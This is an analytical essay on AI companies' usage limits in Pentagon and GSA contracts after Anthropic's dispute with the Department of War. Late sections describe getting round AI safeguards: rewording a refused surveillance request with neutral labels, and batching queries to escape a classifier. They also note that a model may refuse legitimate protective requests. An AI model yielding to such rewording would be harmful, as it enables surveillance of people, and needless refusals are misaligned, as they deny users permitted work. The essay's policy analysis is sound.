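OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published the main clauses a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's bans, and OpenAI thought its contract protected those limits better than Anthropic's had.

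The opening clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text doesn't specify whose requirements or protocols these are. In a dispute, the Pentagon could cite the operational requirements and OpenAI could cite the safety protocols.

The weapons clause forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition removes much of the limit. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's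 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the Pentagon decided that a commander exercises enough judgment by launching a drone swarm, the clause might not stop the model from picking the swarm's targets. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in such weapons, but that requirement also comes from the directive.

The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a human, so it's narrower than OpenAI's third red line.

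The February text requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and the main intelligence laws and orders when it handles private information. It also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The ban probably rules out very little, because a surveillance programme with even loose internal rules isn't unconstrained. The model may assist domestic law enforcement only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow.

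### What did the March amendment change?

The deal was unpopular. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Tillipman thinks this backlash, rather than a legal review, led to the amendment OpenAI announced on 2 March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

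The amendment adds that the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

The second sentence is an improvement because it addresses an existing Pentagon practice. Warren notes that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The sentence also makes it harder for the Pentagon to argue that analysing bought data isn't surveillance.

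The word "intentionally" weakens the promise. Suppose analysts ask the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts using phone data from a broker, and the result includes detailed profiles of 3,000 Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it had kept its promise because the analysts weren't trying to monitor those people. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or has procedures for handling them. The Pentagon has a decent reason for wanting a qualifier, since without one an analyst could accidentally put it in breach. A promise to delete the profiles would have protected both the analyst and the Americans.

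According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement. This may be the easiest limit to check, because it depends on which organisation is using the model, not why. OpenAI described the assurance but didn't publish any contract wording for it.

### Who decides what the limit means?

Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to uses the law allows. Most of OpenAI's published limits prohibit only what the law or Pentagon policy already prohibits.

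Suppose the Pentagon buys phone location records and wants to use a model to identify everyone who attended several protests. Its lawyers conclude that this is legal. Anthropic's ban would still prohibit the search if it amounted to mass surveillance of Americans. The lawyers' conclusion would be nearly decisive under OpenAI's February text, because a court might disagree with them, but probably not until long after the search.

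The March amendment is somewhere in between. Identifying protesters looks like deliberate tracking, and the amendment specifically mentions bought data. But its main sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the ban reinforces the law or that it goes no further than the law. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because the rest of the published text leaves interpretation to the government. The first reading seems at least as natural for the sentence on bought data, which would do very little if it banned only illegal purchases.

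Limits that follow the law benefit a military because commanders have one set of rules whichever company's model they use, and elected officials can change those rules. But the Pentagon can also change some of them by itself, which is a problem for the supplier. OpenAI says its contract preserves the standards in force at signing, but as Tillipman found, the published wording gives that claim only limited support.

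A free-standing ban, which applies even to legal uses, also has to be enforced. Anthropic had one but couldn't see whether the Pentagon was complying. The ban's advantage is that the Pentagon's lawyers would have had to tell a commander that a legal search still broke the contract.

### What does OpenAI control outside the text?

OpenAI places more weight on how it delivers the model. It hosts the model only in the cloud, which keeps it off "edge devices", equipment in the field such as drones. It also controls the safety stack, so it can update the classifiers and, it says, check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company refuses to supply a version without safety training.

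OpenAI argues that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons because these would need the model on board. The argument is good when applied to a missile interceptor, which can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, but weaker for a slow drone with a satellite link. Some LUCAS drones already take new instructions from a remote operator, and a model in the cloud could in principle send those instructions instead.

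OpenAI says it could also terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. But it hasn't published the terms for giving notice or for letting the Pentagon correct a breach, and termination can't undo a search that analysts have already run. OpenAI may not even be able to terminate the contract during a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

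### What if the safety stack blocks a lawful use?

The Pentagon's right to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes could conflict with OpenAI's "full discretion" over the safety stack. For example, a classifier might block an officer's request to rank buildings for an air strike that military lawyers have approved. Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology that which provision would control depends on contract language that neither side has made public.

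Hegseth's January memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. In September, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests, in a companion story to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI could agree to this without giving up its discretion over what to block, because choosing to block less is a use of that discretion.

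Altman doesn't seem to expect a fight with the Pentagon. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would put up with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon can't easily override a classifier on a service that OpenAI runs, but it can move the work to another supplier. If Altman is right about the competition, OpenAI's control therefore depends partly on having the better model.

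### The eight agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon made such a move easier on 1 May, when it announced agreements to put AI from more companies on its classified networks. It first named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, then added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By then SpaceX owned xAI, which had made its own deal for classified work in February.

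The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use". In it, the department also promises to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* (2026) quotes officials who wanted a military that "avoids depending on any one single company or set of limitations". The aim is sensible whatever one thinks of Anthropic's bans, because the Pentagon had just learned how hard it was to replace the only model on its classified systems.

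The Next Web concludes that all the companies accepted terms without the restrictions Anthropic wanted. This is probably true of free-standing bans, but the public evidence doesn't establish the broader conclusion. The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from a press release, and OpenAI's contract shows that an agreement for "all lawful purposes" can contain other limits.

Nvidia mostly makes chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models, so they give up less by accepting every lawful use than a developer whose own model the military uses. Microsoft, however, enforced a rule against mass surveillance of civilians when it cut off part of the Israeli defence ministry's service in 2025, and it hasn't said whether its Pentagon agreement contains a similar rule. Reflection is the most unusual company on the list because, as Warren pointed out, it had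 not publicly released any AI model as of July.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The last question bears on the February dispute. If the Pentagon offered other companies terms it had refused Anthropic, its claim that it couldn't accept private limits would look weaker. But OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, so Anthropic might have been able to get them.

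Biddle reports that The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments, and include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. When the article appeared in September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

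The documents show that the four developers agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", intelligence and automated decision-making. This brings them closer to the military's work than selling an ordinary software licence would, so they have more chances to notice a use they dislike. But they also have a harder time arguing that they are only selling a general product.

The Pentagon now has several models to choose from. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the tuning removes refusals, an officer may rarely learn the contract's terms on them.

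### The civilian clause

GSA's March draft of AI clause 552.239-7001 would have set a similar standard in the contracts it manages. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the AI system for any lawful government purpose, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), this meant a supplier couldn't use its standard content rules, safety guardrails or default refusals to turn down a government request.

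The draft didn't require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A supplier could switch off a separate filter that blocks questions about explosives, but if the model itself had learned in training to decline them, the supplier might have been able to comply only by retraining it, which the draft didn't require. Jenner & Block suggested that suppliers check whether a configurable version of their product could solve the problem.

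Another rule would have made misuse harder to detect. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it would have required suppliers to keep their "eyes off" government data, allowing people to review it only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. Agencies have good reason to keep a contractor's staff from reading tax records or medical files. But a supplier that can't look at the prompts will struggle to learn whether an agency is using its model for surveillance. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon, which includes monitoring and cleared staff, would fit badly with such a rule.

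GSA originally gave the public two weeks to comment. After an outcry it extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of its master contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza says industry is concerned about the clause's scope, its applicability and whether companies could comply in practice. Tillipman objected more broadly that contracts are the wrong place to make policy on surveillance and weapons, because they bind only the parties and lack the public debate behind a statute.

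The June redraft dealt with much of the industry criticism. Crowell & Moring reports that it covered only large language models that process government data, and exempted AI built into common products such as word processors. It limited the government's licence to each contract's purposes and to the model's commercially available features. Under that wording, an agency that bought a model to translate visa forms couldn't rely on the licence to profile the applicants. But the limit would depend on how the agency itself described the work, and a broad enough description would remove it.

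### What is Congress considering?

Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

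The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The text is weaker on Anthropic's other concern, surveillance of Americans. It draws mostly on a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which has less specific protections than rival Democratic proposals. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

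Limits set by statute would be legal limits on the buyer rather than limits imposed by a supplier, but they would affect contracts like OpenAI's. If a statute required a human to be able to stop every autonomous weapon, OpenAI's weapons clause would cover that requirement without a new negotiation, and the Pentagon couldn't remove the requirement by rewriting its directive.

As of mid-October, the Senate's version of the bill had got no further than committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

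A separate bill from Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks would have the Pentagon watch its suppliers more closely. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and any cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

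Such disclosure would answer part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, that it couldn't tell what a supplier might have built into a model. It would apply to every large supplier, including those that accept all lawful uses.

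## Which precedents fit AI models, and which do not?

The best comparison for an AI model depends partly on how the developer delivers it. A developer can run the model on its own servers, install it on the military's network, or publish its weights for anyone to download.

| Delivery | What the developer can do during use | Closest older product |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Read requests, block them and suspend the customer | A satellite service |
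| On the customer's classified network | Nothing, and it may not see the requests | A delivered weapon |
| Published weights | Nothing, and it may not know who has a copy | A chip sold through distributors |

### Hosted and installed models

A company that hosts a model can control its use more precisely than SpaceX can control Starlink. SpaceX knows where a terminal is and how fast it is moving, so its speed cap affects every fast terminal, whatever it is for. An AI company can read each request, so it could block a request to plan a drone strike and allow one to translate a weather report. But then its staff or software has to look at military secrets, which is why OpenAI uses people with security clearances.

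When a supplier hosts the model, the military also risks losing access during an operation, as Ukrainian troops reportedly lost Starlink service during an offensive at Kherson. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the danger of a supplier disabling the model mid-operation. The contract may take away OpenAI's right to do that, but OpenAI would still be able to because it hosts the model. Anthropic never had that ability with Claude on classified networks.

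According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. An American inspector can check a foreign missile store by counting the missiles, but counting doesn't help with software because it isn't used up. The risk scores might help. A contract could require the Pentagon's own inspector general to review the highest-scoring prompts each year and report whether any involved a banned use, so Anthropic would get an answer without reading the prompts.

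An installed model also goes out of date, as an F-35's mission data does, so the developer regains some influence with every new version. The D.C. Circuit relied on this when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion. The F-35 comparison is imperfect because new mission data helps a jet recognise more radars, while a new model might decline work that the old one did.

### Llama and the Chinese army

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence whose acceptable use policy bans military uses and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a military tool meant to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Their paper didn't specify whether the army had put it into service.

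Meta said that the use was unauthorised and against its policy, and it played down the importance of one outdated model. It could not take the model back. A few days later it made an exception to the policy for American national security agencies and their contractors, and it has since extended the exception to allied governments. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American defence contractors most, because their lawyers check licence terms.

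Texas Instruments had a similar problem because customers could buy its chips from distributors. But every new radar needs another chip, so a chip maker that finds the distributor can still cut off the supply. An army needs to download Llama only once. It can then also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which is far easier than redesigning a chip.

### Why do trained refusals have no close match?

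The HIMARS launchers that the Pentagon reportedly altered for Ukraine couldn't fire ATACMS missiles, regardless of the target or who gave the order. But an AI model's trained refusal depends on how the model interprets a request.

Some of Anthropic's training is fairly specific. The D.C. Circuit gives the example that Claude won't help anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But the court also describes training in broad principles, including respect for individual privacy and political freedom. Nobody can list in advance every request that a model will decline because of such principles, and a model that declines a request may accept it if it is reworded.

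The closest comparison may be a contractor's employee who refuses an instruction. But an officer can ask the employee for reasons or give the job to a colleague. Every copy of a model has had the same training, so the same refusal could occur in every headquarters at once.

In a filing described by the California court, the government said Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance to reflect the company's moral views, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. The court took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the designation by signing. The Pentagon has good reason to worry about secret changes, but OpenAI, Google and xAI, which did sign, could make them too.

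### One request under five kinds of limit

Suppose an agency buys phone location records from a data broker. Each record has a device number, a time and a place, but no name. The agency asks a model to work out where each phone is overnight, match those places with address lists, and name everyone who went to any of 40 gun shows.

The agency may well consider this legal. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it didn't think the ruling applied to data it bought.

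A warranty would not stop the agency. It would matter only afterwards, if the model confused two brothers at the same address and agents questioned the wrong one. The developer could then point out that it had never promised accurate matches. The warranty would be irrelevant if the list were accurate, although the people on it worry most about accurate surveillance.

A licence term banning mass surveillance could prevent the search if the agency's lawyers read it and agreed that 40 gun shows counted as "mass". If they disagreed, the search would go ahead, and the developer might hear about it from a journalist a year later. It could then sue, probably for damages.

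With a service control, a classifier would flag the search, and the developer could block it or suspend the account within seconds. But an analyst could ask the model to match 500 phones at a time and combine the results in a spreadsheet. Each batch might look like routine work, so the developer would have to compare requests over days or weeks to detect the search. It would also need permission to look at those requests, and agencies have good reasons to refuse.

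An end-use promise would apply from the day the agency signed it. The most useful version would copy the Swiss rule on re-exports and require the agency to ask the developer before using the model on Americans' data, which gives the agency a simple question to answer before it starts. If the developer found out that the agency hadn't asked, it could withhold the next version. The Pentagon would dislike this clause more than an ordinary ban, because one of its complaints about Anthropic was that it might have to phone the company for an exception.

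A model trained to refuse certain requests would do so when it received them, even on a classified network, and nobody at the developer would need to know. But it might decline to name people who attended gun shows, then complete the same task if the analyst relabelled the people as "entities" and the shows as "sites". It might also decline a request that protects soldiers, such as checking whether a broker's data reveals which phones stay overnight at an American base.

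Once the developer's model is on the agency's network, a trained refusal is therefore the only one of these limits that can stop the search without the agency's cooperation, and the hardest for the agency to plan around.

### Does a supplier's limit take control from the military?

The government mainly argues that operational control belongs to the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. When the D.C. Circuit let the supply chain risk designation stand in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, 2026). *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the September decision affirmed Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need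 not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

Two narrow bans are much less restrictive than a veto over operations in general. But the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. Her warning is weak as a point about contracts, because Anthropic couldn't have added a ban to a signed agreement by itself. It is stronger as a point about training, because the Pentagon doesn't negotiate the principles that go into the next model. Anthropic (2026) complained in its appeal brief that the "about-face" on usage restrictions was the Pentagon's. The complaint is fair, because the Pentagon had worked under both bans before it objected to them.

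### What did Anthropic's supporters argue?

The trade associations' brief comes closest to arguing that limits on AI use are ordinary. TechNet and the other groups point out that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial technology wherever practicable. They argue that companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding.

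The 1994 law doesn't require an agency to buy a product whose terms rule out the agency's mission. The associations also argue that companies use Claude to write and test code throughout their products, and often can't tell afterwards which lines it wrote. This makes a ban on Claude very expensive to obey. But it also helps the Pentagon more than the associations intended, because the Pentagon can then depend on Anthropic through products whose makers never mentioned Claude.

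In some of the most prominent briefs, Anthropic's supporters didn't try to show that such limits are normal. Newsday (2026) reports that 22 former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, supported Anthropic. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), the officials argued that civilian leaders were misusing national security powers to punish a company that had displeased them, and that this would damage the partnerships that give troops the best technology.

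Eight companies signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks within about two months of the designation, so the Pentagon can reply that suppliers haven't stopped working with it. The agreements are decent evidence about companies willing to accept every lawful use, but they're weak evidence about companies that would rather not bid than give up a limit.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a narrower legal argument to the California court. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, he said that Congress wrote these laws for enemies working in secret, and that a vendor negotiating in good faith is a different problem. Rozenshtein does not dismiss the Pentagon's concerns; he co-wrote the early Lawfare analysis that found Claude's "vendor reliability issues" concerning from the government's perspective.

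His distinction between secret and open conduct works well for contract terms, which the Pentagon can read, but less well for training, because even a well-meaning company can't say exactly what its model will refuse. Still, an unpredictable refusal is a defect to test for. Treating it as sabotage requires either evidence of intent or a reading of the statute as broad as the D.C. Circuit majority's.

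Free speech groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argued that Claude's output expresses Anthropic's choices, so forcing the company to change it would be compelled speech. That would be a serious objection to an order under the Defense Production Act, but a much weaker one to a customer who wants a different product, since Anthropic can decline to sell it.

### Exclusion without punishment

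Several of Anthropic's supporters accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from it. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and found another company. The signatories included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). A group of former judges said that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic" (KVIA). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) asked for a ruling that would preserve the Pentagon's power to exclude risky suppliers but make it follow the required steps, especially looking for less intrusive measures.

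A Lawfare commentary tests this position by reversing the politics. In its example, if xAI refused to let the government use Grok for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, a future president should be able to drop the company. People who support Anthropic's right to set limits have to accept the same right for a company whose limits they dislike, along with the government's right to stop using either company.

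Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar distinction. Courts give the government more freedom to react to a company's speech when the government acts as a customer, by ending or refusing a contract, than when it uses its power over the public. She held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond a customer's powers because they affected companies' private dealings and were meant to deter others.

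The Pentagon replies that cancelling its own contract would have left Claude in other contractors' products. This is a good argument for keeping Claude out of those contractors' military work, but not for barring them from all business with Anthropic. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

### Is Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

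The reasoning behind Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare resembles that of a warranty. The company's usage policy restricts applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based this view on its training and testing.

Under full autonomy, as the D.C. Circuit describes it, Claude would identify an object as a military target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the weapon. If Claude made each of the two judgments correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 20 of every 1,000 decisions would contain a mistake. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how often human crews err in the same conditions. The Lawfare commentary raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could reduce both civilian and military casualties.

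The evidence made public in the 2026 case favours Anthropic, but it consists mostly of expert opinion. The Google and OpenAI employees wrote in their brief that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their agreement is more persuasive because they work for Anthropic's competitors, though people who volunteer to sign such a brief aren't a random sample. The California court also found it undisputed that models like Claude can make mistaken judgments, and that the risk grows when they act with little human supervision.

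Doubts about Claude's reliability have been raised against Anthropic, but they are some of the best support for its position. Michael warned that Claude might have hidden biases or get worse over time, and Axios reported that Judge Katsas called the model "unpredictable" at the May hearing. If these doubts justify keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's computer systems, they are a much stronger reason not to let it fire missiles.

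The Pentagon can point to government customers' praise for Claude's performance and to a Washington Post report, cited by Tillipman, that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. But the military said that humans made the final decisions, so this is evidence that Claude helped people choose targets, not that it could replace them. A group of digital and civil rights organisations argued that the system left people too little time to judge whether its targets were lawful. If they are right, the more immediate danger is rushed human approval, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover.

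This evidence does not include a published error rate for a particular weapon, and the opinions date from the first half of 2026. Developers have released better models since then, so a reliability limit should come with a test and a date for repeating it. The older precedents support this approach. A supplier that knows of a danger should warn the military, which then decides whether to accept it. Amodei's emails were a good example of such a warning. The ban went further, because the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to lift it. But Anthropic based its reliability argument on what Claude could currently do, so the argument might not apply to a better model. The risk to bystanders is a reason to require a very convincing test before lifting the ban.

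### Is the surveillance ban an ethical refusal?

Anthropic justified its surveillance ban partly on reliability, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The Pentagon could test for that. But most of Anthropic's objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective.

The closest precedents are Motorola's refusal to supply parts for landmines and Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200. The second is the better match because Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance of civilians and kept most of its other business with the customer. A group of Catholic theologians defended Anthropic on similar grounds, writing that limits on technology that can violate life, dignity and freedom reflect "caution, not defiance".

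It is hard to decide where acceptable analysis ends. The Lawfare commentary suggests that intelligence agencies might need AI to search public information for genuine threats. Elected officials have a better claim than Anthropic to decide how much of this searching a country should allow, and a company that sets its own limit may choose the wrong one.

Anthropic argues that the law hasn't caught up with the technology, and the purchased location data partly supports this. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency said it had given special permission to search Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. If the agency dropped its permission rule, an analyst with a capable model could run thousands of such searches in a day. A ban in Anthropic's contract would protect Americans only from searches that use Claude, whereas Congress could require a warrant for the data whatever model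 an agency uses.
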